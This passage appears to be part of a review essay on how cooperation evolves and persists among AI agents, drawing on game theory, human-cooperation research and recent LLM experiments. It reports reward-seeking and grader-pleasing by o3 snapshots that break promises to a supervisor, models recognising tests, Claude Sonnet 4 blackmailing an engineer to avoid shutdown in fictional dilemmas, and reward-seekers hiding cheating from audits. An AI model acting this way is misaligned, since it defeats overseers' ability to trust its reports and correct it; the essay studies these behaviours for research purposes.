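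In another version, donors could spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Average resources rose for Claude, fell substantially for Gemini and changed little for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent. The threat of punishment may have kept Claude agents generous even though they hardly ever carried it out. Claude's runs also varied widely, so some of its gain may have been luck.

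Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied punishment across generations. Each generation was a group of ten students who played a common-pot game for ten rounds and left written advice for the next group. Anyone could fine those who contributed too little, but each fine was so small that it took four punishers to cancel the gain from contributing nothing. When punishing was free, most students did it from the second generation on. When it cost 1 cent, punishment in one series of groups died out by the fifth generation, then recovered to about five punishers out of ten. So advice can help people coordinate on punishing, but how much they punish depends heavily on what it costs them.

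### Selection or rewriting?

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that selection may not explain the trend, because half of the population also received rewritten strategies between generations. If Claude made every strategy it rewrote 8 percentage points more generous, and the survivors were no more generous than the agents they outlasted, the average donation would rise by 4 points per generation without selection for generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents less so.

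A weak bias can be enough. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, modelled learners who share a slight leaning towards some behaviour. If they only conform, the population ends up wherever the leaning points, whatever its original tradition. If they also copy the successful, it settles at

(pL + fB)/(p + f),

where L is the behaviour the leaning favours, B is the behaviour that pays best, and p and f are the strengths of the two pulls. For example, if the leaning favours donating 80 per cent, the payoffs favour 20 per cent, and the payoffs pull three times as hard, the population settles at 35 per cent. Copies of one model are likely to share their leanings even more closely than people do.

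An experimenter can separate the two pulls by keeping the rewriting but choosing survivors at random. In October 2026, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using arithmetic instead of donations. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts, answered one problem per round for 25 rounds. One market fined agents for wrong answers. Another charged them for every token, the unit of text a model generates, and did not penalise mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a prompt rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. In the control condition, two random agents left each round, and their replacements' prompts were rewritten from those of random agents. Agents never learned the market's rules or whether their answers were right, so they could not adapt strategically.

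| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Market that fined errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the control, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half the rise in the market that fined errors. The control's rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but without the control, all of the market's improvement would have seemed to come from selection. The final difference between the two conditions was significant, so selection did contribute. The evidence for an effect of selection is stronger in the market that charged for tokens, because accuracy fell there, while rewriting alone seemed to raise it.

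These agents never dealt with each other, so the study does not show what made Claude's donations grow. Repeating the donation experiment with randomly chosen survivors would test that directly. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed even though nobody penalised it, because Claude needed tokens to work out the answers. Selecting for agents that use few tokens could damage cooperation in the same way if cooperation takes thought. Rehm's agents, for example, survived scarcity more often when they could reason at greater length.

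### Newer models and larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested whether copying the successful favours cooperation among newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote thousands of strategies as short programs, half when told to be selfish and half when told to serve the group. In the simulation, 512 users each chose a model and one of the two attitudes, and tended to copy users who had earned more. Occasionally a user switched to a random model or attitude. These switches favoured neither attitude, so they could not produce a trend the way biased rewriting can.

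The table gives results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent at the worst possible outcome and 100 per cent at the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users serving the group, groups of 4 | Users serving the group, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a disaster if half contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

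Small groups help because chance makes some of them entirely cooperative, and these can outperform the rest. If half of all users serve the group, about one in 16 groups of four consists only of such users, while a group of 64 almost never does. But group size also changed the incentive to contribute, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. In the common-pot game, a player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 points in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

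The result fits *CoopEval*, where simulated selection left almost no cooperation unless a mechanism such as repeated play or contracts supported it. Neither study repeats Vallinder and Hughes's procedure, in which new agents read and revise advice from earlier ones. Newer work still finds differences between developers. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that Chinese labs' models differ in the cooperative equilibria they reach.

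A developer who wants turnover to favour cooperation should therefore not simply keep the highest scorers from one large population. Replacing whole groups according to their total score would be closer to cultural group selection, as long as newcomers learn from their own group. A parallel run with random replacement would show how much of any trend comes from the way newcomers revise what they learn.

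### What people and AI systems inherit

People inherit general capacities and inclinations through their genes, and learn most local norms from others. AI systems have more ways of passing these on, which differ in what they preserve.

| Channel | Norms | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | General inclinations, such as readiness to learn norms | Harmful mutations spread slowly, and selection can remove them |
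| Human teaching | Local norms, which each learner reinterprets | Reasons drop out, and shared biases accumulate |
| Copied weights | Everything the model has learned, exactly | Every copy has the same faults |
| Training on an earlier model's outputs | Habits that show in the outputs | Mistakes, and possibly traits nobody can see in the text |
| Inherited prompts | Explicit rules that people can read and edit | Each rewriting can shift the rule |
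| Shared memory files | Precedents, agreements and reputations | False records and old grudges |

Copying a model's weights preserves a cooperative norm perfectly, but because new agents don't have to learn their norms afresh, they also miss the chance to lose a bad one. Prompts are closer to human teaching and can pass on a new norm within minutes. But if agents shorten them, as Partington and colleagues' participants shortened their advice, later agents may inherit a rule without the reason for it, which would make it hard to tell when the rule no longer applies. Memory files can carry a reputation from one agent to its successor, including one based on recent events, which copied weights alone cannot carry. They can also prolong conflicts, since agents in *The Memory Curse* cooperated less when they remembered more.

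Training on an earlier model's outputs is the hardest channel to inspect. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too, even though the sequences contain no reference to them. This effect is called subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the student can also acquire traits related to the teacher's. A selfish tendency might therefore pass to the next model even if a developer removed every selfish sentence from the data.

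Researchers still dispute how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Researchers have also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so those results cannot show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

### Whether model releases are generations

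Successive releases of an AI model resemble human generations in some ways. The developer can correct old habits in each new release, and retiring a model ends its direct influence, although its outputs may remain in the training data of later models. But the developer redesigns each model deliberately, and a new model need not learn from the one before.

Models' norms change between releases. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tested how models judge people who helped or refused to help others. Across releases, most model families moved from image scoring, which condemns every refusal, towards a norm that better supports cooperation. However, in Affonso's tests, cooperation rose across one developer's releases and fell across another's, so turnover alone does not seem to make models consistently more or less cooperative.

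How norms change between generations of models depends on how the models are selected. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Model releases mostly fit the breeder scenario, because developers decide which models to build on and which to withdraw. Users add market pressure by switching to models that serve them better, but this pressure need not favour cooperation with anyone else. For example, a seller has good reason to choose a stronger negotiator like the one in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, while the buyer pays more as a result and has no say in the choice.

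Müller and colleagues warn that AI could come to dominate or replace humans if its evolution escaped control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is, a case he also makes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh call for measurable criteria for when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

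Agents that copy and revise each other's prompts already have variation and inheritance, and Pilgrim and colleagues showed on a small scale that a market can supply selection. As long as developers still decide which models and prompts get copied, they can take into account how well an agent's counterparts do. For example, they can prefer a negotiating agent whose trading partners also do well.

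## Whether trained cooperation lasts when conditions change

A developer can choose to copy only those agents whose partners also do well, but has to judge this from how the agents behave in training. An agent in training may deal with the same partners for hundreds of rounds and have a reputation to protect, but after deployment it may deal with a stranger only once, with nobody watching. Until the agent faces that situation, the developer can't tell whether it learned to cooperate in general or only when cooperating benefits it.

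Adjusting the rewards does little to separate an agent that cooperates regardless of reward from one that cooperates only when that earns more. Suppose the developer adds single encounters to the training. Under the usual payoffs, defecting earns more, so training favours the second agent, which the developer does not want. If the developer adds a large enough reward for cooperating in these encounters, both agents cooperate. The outcome depends on which rule a learner picks up when both fit its rewards equally well.

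### Why people help strangers

People seem to have picked up something closer to the first rule. They tip waiters in cities they will never visit again and give money to people they will never meet. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) reviews experiments that tried to rule out every selfish reason for such behaviour. Players never learned whom they had played with, and in several experiments even the experimenters could not see what any one person had chosen. In one-shot games where a second player could repay a first player's cooperation, typically 40 to 60 per cent of second players gave more when they had received more. A similar share often gave nothing, whatever the first player had done.

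According to the "big mistake" hypothesis, this generosity is left over from life in small groups. Our ancestors dealt mostly with relatives and neighbours, who could return a favour or tell others about a refusal. Helping whoever was at hand usually benefited the helper, and people still tend to do it even though they now meet many strangers. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, compare this tendency to the human appetite for sugar and fat, which was useful when both were scarce. If the hypothesis is right, people gain nothing by helping strangers, and natural selection should slowly make such help rarer.

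Fehr and Henrich object that people can tell a lasting relationship from a single meeting. In a common-pot game where players could punish each other, people contributed 95 per cent of their money when they stayed in the same group and 60 to 70 per cent when they met only once. Fehr and Henrich point out that many other primates live in small groups and meet repeatedly without becoming generous to non-relatives. These primates don't start cooperating by mistake when zoos keep them in unnaturally large groups. Raihani and Bshary add that ancestral foragers probably did meet strangers, for instance through trade and feuds.

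The first objection rules out a crude version of the hypothesis, in which people cannot tell the two situations apart, but not a tendency to cooperate that weakens among strangers without disappearing. The comparison with other primates is a bigger problem for AI developers, because it means that small groups and repeated meetings are not enough to produce such a tendency. Even a tolerant species can be less tolerant in some settings. Captive marmosets, for example, shared food less readily than wild ones.

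### A bet on meeting again

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, questioned whether anyone can know that an encounter is the last. People who can't be sure can make the mistake of helping someone they never see again, which wastes one favour, or of cheating someone they keep meeting, which may lose them years of cooperation.

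The team simulated 500 agents per generation. Half of the pairs met once and half met repeatedly. Each agent received a cue, a number that tended to be higher in repeated pairs, and used it to judge as accurately as possible which kind of pair it was in. It then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. An inherited number set how often an agent cooperated when it believed the pair would meet only once. This number began near zero and could evolve over 10,000 generations, as agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs.

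An agent that defects saves c. If it turns out to be in a repeated pair with a tit-for-tat player, it forfeits b − c in every later round. Let p be the chance that a belief in a single encounter is wrong, and n the average number of rounds in a repeated pair. Cooperating is then the better bet when

p(n − 1)(b − c) > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, p must exceed 1/8 if repeated pairs average five rounds, and 1/18 if they average ten. The table compares these thresholds with how often agents evolved to cooperate when they believed they would never meet the partner again.

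| Chance that the belief is wrong | Average rounds in repeated pairs | Chance needed for cooperation to pay | Cooperation that evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | 5.6% | 96% |
| 7% | 10 | 5.6% | 47% |

In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to form a belief could evolve. They came to cooperate in about 60 per cent of single encounters and to defect in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. People in Fehr and Henrich's common-pot example show a similar pattern. The games are too different to compare the figures, but the simulation shows that agents can be generous towards strangers and still be able to tell single encounters from repeated ones.

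Both explanations trace generosity to repeated meetings, and both imply that people gain nothing by it in a laboratory where the experimenter guarantees a single encounter. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, compare this to men's attraction to women who use contraception. Attraction evolved to respond to signs such as age and health, not to contraception, which is a modern invention. The big mistake hypothesis holds that our ancestors hardly ever had to decide how to treat someone they would not meet again, whereas Delton and colleagues argue that they did have to decide and that generosity was the better policy.

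Raihani and Bshary discuss another possibility, that people help strangers in order to find out who would make a good partner. This could work for AI agents too, but only if they can choose whom to deal with afterwards.

### Whether agents should be uncertain about the future

A developer who relies on the big mistake hypothesis would train agents only in lasting relationships. Such agents learn neither to cooperate in a single encounter nor that defecting would benefit them there, so their behaviour in one depends on how they generalise. A language model has also learned from its training text what a single encounter is. Agarwal describes a model's quick cooperative answers as a "cached" social policy, a habit copied from people. Training on mathematics and programming may teach the model to calculate the payoffs instead of following such habits. If the agent keeps learning in deployment,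 experience will correct the mistake of cooperating in single encounters.

Delton and colleagues' results suggest mixing single and repeated encounters and making them hard to tell apart. An agent that cooperates even when an encounter seems to be the last would then earn more on average, so training would reinforce its generosity. Delton and colleagues expect the same logic to apply to acts that seem unobserved, so a developer could also include situations that look private but in which a partner sometimes finds out what the agent did.

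This protection weakens as agents get better at reading the cues. If an agent's belief that it will meet a partner only once is wrong 16 per cent of the time, cooperation becomes advantageous when relationships average just over four rounds. If the belief is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, relationships have to average more than 51 rounds. A capable agent that can read its partner's instructions or estimate when its own session will end may have very little doubt about whether they will interact again.

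Whether cooperation lasts also depends on how an agent acts when it is certain it won't meet its partner again. In the first set of simulations, an agent used the same setting for every encounter it believed was a one-time meeting, so it was as generous in the clearest cases as in doubtful ones. In the second set, agents defected when the evidence for a one-time meeting was strong enough. A neural network can also respond to the strength of evidence, so it may learn to cooperate when in doubt and defect when sure. A developer would have to check for this by giving the network conclusive evidence that its partner will not return.

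Developers who want agents to be uncertain about how long a relationship will last can leave its length unstated. If they instead keep announcing single encounters that then continue, agents may learn that statements about the future are unreliable, which is a bad lesson for a system that has to follow instructions.

### Cooperation that carries over to new games

Tit-for-tat only makes sense in games where one move counts as cooperating. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that can cooperate in games it has never seen. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" tries to maximise

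own payoff + B × partner's payoff,

where B is the probability, in its own estimation, that the partner has the same values. B works like a stake in the partner, so with b = 3 and c = 1 the agent helps when B exceeds one third. It starts at one half and changes with what the agent sees. If Alice refuses to help Bob without provocation, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish. If she refuses after he has refused her, he learns less, because she may just be reciprocating.

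Bayesian Reciprocators competed against selfish players and unconditional altruists in games where the number of options, the costs, the benefits and the people affected changed every time. Selfish players came to dominate the population when each pair played fewer than three games, and Bayesian Reciprocators did when each pair played three or more. Bayesian Reciprocators also prevailed when players met only once, as long as others observed enough of what happened. But selfish players won when observers misread at least 7.5 per cent of actions.

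An agent can thus keep cooperating where selection would remove it. A Bayesian Reciprocator that meets a stranger once, with nobody watching, still helps, because half the stranger's benefit of 3 is more than its own cost of 1. It will go on helping if a developer stops training it before deployment, but selfish agents will take over if the developer keeps replacing agents that earn less with agents that earn more. The researchers wrote these values into the agent themselves, so the experiment does not show that training would produce them.

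Hsing and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments from the Red-Black Game, then put them into Sugarscape without further training. Sugarscape's 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. After two agents agree on a trade, each can honour the agreement or break it. Hsing and colleagues gave a trained population and an untrained one the same instructions to exploit others. The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5 per cent of encounters, compared with 21.6 per cent for the untrained agents. Among the trained agents, 85 per cent died of old age instead of hunger, compared with 13 per cent of the untrained agents.

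This is impressive transfer, since the two games have little in common and the instructions discouraged cooperation. But trained agents met only each other, and in Sugarscape they needed trade to stay alive. Cooperation therefore benefited them, and the result doesn't show what they would do if it didn't. The control agent, trained on general reasoning problems, played only the Red-Black Game, so some of the improvement in Sugarscape may have come from fine-tuning in general.

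Experience in a new environment may also undo an agent's trained cooperation. Sugarscape agents revise their own beliefs after each encounter. In an untrained population that began neutral, agents with five or fewer successful trades lowered the value they placed on cooperation by one point on a five-point scale, while those with more than twenty raised it by 0.75. Cooperative agents may have found more trades, but an agent that revises its own beliefs could also become selfish after a run of bad partners.

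### Models that learn what the grader rewards

The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. Language models can learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which is similar to learning to cooperate when it benefits them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as a model that shares the developer's aims.

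To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt might not have worked, because a model could disbelieve it or recognise a test.

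Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Later snapshot | 87% | 9% |

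More training increased the effect of the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded from 16 to 78 percentage points. If a developer had tested only models that believed the grader rewarded honesty, the model with more training would have looked more trustworthy. The exact rates should be treated with some caution, because documents about honesty seem to have made models more honest whichever grader preference they described. In 14 other programming tests, models also tended to side with the grader more as training continued, though the size of the increase varied.

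The method would also suit kinds of cooperation other than a promise to a supervisor, and Højmark and colleagues suggest using it to study other dispositions. A developer could train one copy of an agent on documents implying that its partners keep records of how others treat them, and another copy on documents implying that they don't. If both copies cooperated often and at similar rates, that would be better evidence of a cooperative disposition than a high cooperation rate alone.

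### Varying the training conditions

One remedy is to train agents with many partners, games and endings, so that their cooperation doesn't depend on any one of them. Even superficial variety can help. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while some of the worst behaviour appeared when models could use tools. When the team added tool descriptions to the training conversations, even though the tasks didn't require tools, misbehaviour in tests that did involve tools fell substantially.

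Training in varied environments favors any strategy that earns reward in all of them, including pleasing the grader. Suppose each batch of training doubles the odds that a model uses a strategy that earned reward in that batch. If ten batches all come from one environment, the odds of a habit suited only to that environment and the odds of a general strategy both double ten times, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the ten batches come from ten different environments, the odds of each narrow habit double only once, while the odds of the general strategy increase 1,024-fold. The general strategy can then overtake habits that began 500 times as common.

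*Physics of RL* shows in a mathematical toy model that enough additional variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate by the end, even if it starts out rarer. Højmark and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they compared earlier and later stages of one training run and did not change how varied the training was.

Variety would also favour a general willingness to cooperate, provided that cooperation earned reward in all ten environments. It therefore favours general rules over narrow ones, but does not favour one general rule over another. Variety can stop an agent from cooperating only with its own copies, or only in games that look like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it cannot remove the rule "cooperate when that earns more reward", because an agent that follows this rule correctly earns as much as any other in every environment a developer adds. Højmark and colleagues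 make the same point about reward-seekers that correctly predict what the grader will reward.

### Teaching reasons

Another remedy is to teach agents why they should cooperate. Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of stopping Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests on average. The team fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

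The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice. These were much less like the test, since the model didn't have to make the decision itself. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test, and led to better behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

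The experiments do not fully separate the effect of including reasons from the effect of giving better answers. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without this step, the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. The rewriting may have improved the judgement in the answers as well as the explanations. The tests also concerned sabotage and blackmail, and a model that avoids both may still drive a hard bargain with a stranger.

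Good behaviour can also be limited to a narrow setting. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on examples that resemble a test may suppress misbehaviour on that test without reducing it much elsewhere, which would make the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

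A developer also has to choose the right reasons for agents to cooperate. An agent that learns to help partners because they will return the favour has a reason to stop once they can't. Hsing and colleagues avoided this by training only on arguments that appealed to everyone's welfare. When they removed the trained agents from cooperating teams, the remaining untrained agents kept cooperating almost fully in scenarios about a pandemic and AI safety. They cooperated less in an abstract version that mentioned only payoffs. Hsing and colleagues think the untrained agents could reconstruct reasons to cooperate from the more detailed scenarios, though seeing the previous round's outcome may also have helped.

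### Keeping the conditions in place

A developer can also make cooperation serve agents' own interests in deployment, rather than rely on a disposition to cooperate. Agents would keep lasting identities, deal with the same partners repeatedly and face consequences when they cheat. Agarwal favours a future of many agents with limited power, held in check by reputations, audits and institutions. A major advantage of this approach is that it works on self-interested agents and reward-seekers, which the other two remedies may fail to change.

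By Delton and colleagues' argument, such checks may not need to cover every deal. Suppose an agent can gain 1 point by cheating, but would lose a partnership worth 18 if an audit caught it. Auditing slightly more than one deal in 18 is then enough to make honesty the better choice, as long as the agent cannot tell which deals will be audited. It may be hard to keep the agent from telling. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. A reward-seeker will also aim for whatever looks right to the auditor, so it may learn to hide its cheating if the audits are careless.

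Someone also has to enforce cooperation. In one experiment that Fehr and Henrich describe, first players could pay to reward or fine second players after seeing what they had done. The game then ended, so a selfish first player would have kept the money. Many paid anyway, and second players, who expected this, cooperated much more than when no such response was possible. People willing to enforce fairness for no gain made cooperation profitable for others. An operator could pay for enforcement among AI agents instead, but agents from many companies that deal with each other may have no common operator.

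Maintaining the conditions that support cooperation matters most for agents that keep learning after release. A model whose weights are frozen may stay generous even where generosity is no longer rewarded, but a model that keeps learning from its rewards in those settings will learn that defecting brings higher rewards.

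## How fragile and contingent emergent cooperation is

Cooperation can also break down after a single mistake or a change of partner, even if the rewards stay the same. It is fragile if a small change like this ends it, and contingent if rerunning the same process could by chance produce a different outcome.

Cooperation can be fragile or contingent without being both. The rankings among Rachum and colleagues' agents were contingent, since they varied from group to group, but most were stable once they had formed. The one-shot cooperation that Geng and colleagues found is fragile but not especially contingent. Learners reach it from any sufficiently optimistic start, but it disappears when they explore more.

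### Why every strategy can be displaced

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. Axelrod had concluded that reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat were stable in this sense. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy is stable if another round is likely enough. A pure strategy prescribes a definite move after every possible history.

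Two copies of a pure strategy always play the same sequence of moves against each other. A mutant that makes the same moves in that sequence, but would respond differently to other sequences, gets exactly the same payoff, so selection cannot remove it. The mutant may then become common by chance, and a third strategy may be able to exploit it.

*No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) illustrates this fragility with tit-for-tat. Among tit-for-tat players, someone who always cooperates does just as well, because nobody defects. Suppose cooperating gives the other player 3 points (b) and takes 1 from the cooperator (c), and each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. Cooperators of either type then earn 20 points per game from each other on average. A player who always defects earns 3 from a tit-for-tat player but an average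 of 30 from an unconditional cooperator, so defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed about 63 per cent of the population.

A population of defectors can also become open to invasion through random drift. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner's last move, does as well among defectors as they do, so its share of the population can grow by chance. If that share rises above about 10 per cent, ordinary tit-for-tat can invade, because suspicious players cooperate with it every other round. Populations therefore tend to cycle between cooperation and defection.

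Cooperation can still be common despite this instability, because with these payoffs it takes far more drift to make a cooperative population vulnerable to defectors than to make a defecting population vulnerable to cooperators. García and van Veelen point out that the instability affects strategies of any complexity, so making agents more intelligent will not end the cycles. They think the way new strategies arise has more influence than their complexity on how much a population cooperates.

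Something similar could happen to trained agents. If an agent meets only cooperators, it gets no reward for being able to retaliate, and further training on other tasks could erase that ability without lowering its score. The developer might not notice until the agent met a defector. Keeping some defectors among the training partners would reward the agent for staying able to respond to them.

### What mistakes do to reciprocity

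Two tit-for-tat players echo each mistake until another mistake cancels it, so half of all their moves in a long enough game are defections, however rare mistakes are. The table shows what happens in very long games when 1 per cent of moves are mistakes. The last column does not account for mistakes.

| Strategy used by both players | Cooperative moves | Points lost per round to a partner who always defects |
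|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives a quarter of defections | 96% | 0.25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 97% | 0.5 |
| Grim trigger | 1.5% | 0 |

The two strategies that recover well from mistakes are also the two that a constant defector can exploit. An agent that will meet both constant defectors and cooperators who make mistakes has to balance the risk of being exploited against the risk of failing to recover from a mistake.

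Mistakes can also make a strategy more stable. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that when there is always some chance of error, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history of play. Mistakes produce histories that would otherwise never occur, so a mutant that handles them worse earns less than the established strategy.

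As with reinforcement learners, tit-for-tat fails this condition, while win-stay, lose-shift meets it when b = 3, c = 1 and the chance of another round is above one half. But always defecting also meets it, so mistakes can protect a population of defectors just as well.

### Cooperation that depends on too little exploration

In Geng and colleagues' one-shot donation game, two identical learners begin with the same optimistic estimates. While their estimates favor cooperation, both mostly cooperate. If the estimates start to favor defection, both switch at about the same time, so defecting earns them nothing and they soon go back to cooperating. Each has learned that its rewards fall when it defects, although its partner's defection caused the drop.

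Geng and colleagues' formulas give the following cooperation rates for b = 3 and c = 1. The rates include cooperative moves the learner made at random.

| Share of moves chosen at random | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 44% | 22% |

Cooperation drops suddenly at 1 − √(c/b), or about 42 per cent. Above that, the learners cooperate only by random choice. An experimenter who tested only up to 10 per cent could easily mistake them for committed cooperators. Pairing a learner with a partner that always cooperates would expose the mistake, because the learner could then learn that defecting earns one point more.

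Exploration during training can also affect how agents behave after the exploration ends. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. All the agents shared one neural network, a common way to make training more efficient. Weng and Lee varied how randomly the agents chose early in training, reduced the randomness, then switched off learning and measured cooperation.

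Cooperation collapsed when agents had explored more, especially if the payoffs strongly favoured defection. Weng and Lee attribute this to the agents' shared network, which had come to represent cooperation and defection in overlapping ways. Cooperation held up better when they divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, and also when they gave the network information about training progress and exploration. Both results support their explanation. But some of the cooperation at low exploration may have been the illusory kind, which more exploration should remove.

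In games that require coordination, the agents' own learning adds noise because each update changes the behavior their partners are adapting to. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) finds that under standard learning methods, cooperation collapses irreversibly once this noise passes a threshold, even if mutual cooperation is much better for everyone.

This seems to conflict with Geng and colleagues' stag hunt, where noise moved learners from hares to stags. The difference may lie in which outcome is easier to leave. In that stag hunt, hunters earned 4 each if they caught a stag together and 1 each if both chased hares. A hunter who went for the stag alone got 0, and one who chased hares alone got 2. The chance that noise dislodges learners falls exponentially with the number of interactions used for each update, and the exponent was 64 times as large for leaving stags as for leaving hares. A designer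 can make the cooperative outcome harder to leave by raising the reward for a successful joint hunt, and easier to reach by compensating a hunter who goes for the stag alone.

### The argument that kindness was an accident

Even if a training environment produces sturdy cooperation, the agents in it may not become kind. Nate Soares argued this in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), responding to the hope that minds raised among other agents, and rewarded for getting on with them, would tend to come to care about others much as humans do.

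According to Soares, kindness presumably helped our ancestors win trust and form alliances, and so leave more children. He argues that other traits could have done the same, such as a record of honesty or a mind that others can easily read. Experiments support this. Song and colleagues' COOPER agent earned trust by cooperating, but apparently did so to get help in return. The win-stay, lose-shift strategy also sustains cooperation without either player caring about the other.

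Soares points out that even if an AI came to adopt some of its partners' goals, many details would still be open, including how much weight it gave those goals, how long its patience lasted and what it counted as cheating. Humans represent only one way of settling such details. For instance, power tends to corrupt people, and they have learned to watch for it. An AI's kindness might fail under some other condition that nobody knew to guard against.

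Soares also thinks empathy may depend on how human brains work. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online companion, develops this idea, suggesting that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a template. Because this simulation is not fully separate from a person's own feelings, people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. An AI has no human body and does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

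The companion also describes hypothetical aliens who could sense exactly how closely related they were and never developed a more general warmth. Rosseau and colleagues' artificial agents similarly helped partners only when they shared enough genes. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, another page of the companion, suggests that our ancestors' limited ability to track relatedness and deceive each other was important for human kindness. AI agents may be better at both.

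The companion paper describes culture as another source of luck. The movement against slavery, it suggests, probably couldn't have succeeded without the Christian belief that God made everyone equal. Developers therefore can't expect an AI to become good just because they raise it like a child, since a different kind of mind would respond differently to the same upbringing.

Finally, Soares argues that kindness may not survive reflection. An AI might notice that it cares only about people it can see, and resolve the inconsistency by caring about nobody. Or it might decide that game theory is a better guide and drop its kind impulses. The evidence from language models is mixed. Longer reasoning often made models less cooperative in the online poll Agarwal describes. It helped Rehm's agents survive scarcity, but they did so by expelling members. Soares has in mind an AI that rewrites its own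 values, however, and none of these models was doing that.

### Replies to the argument

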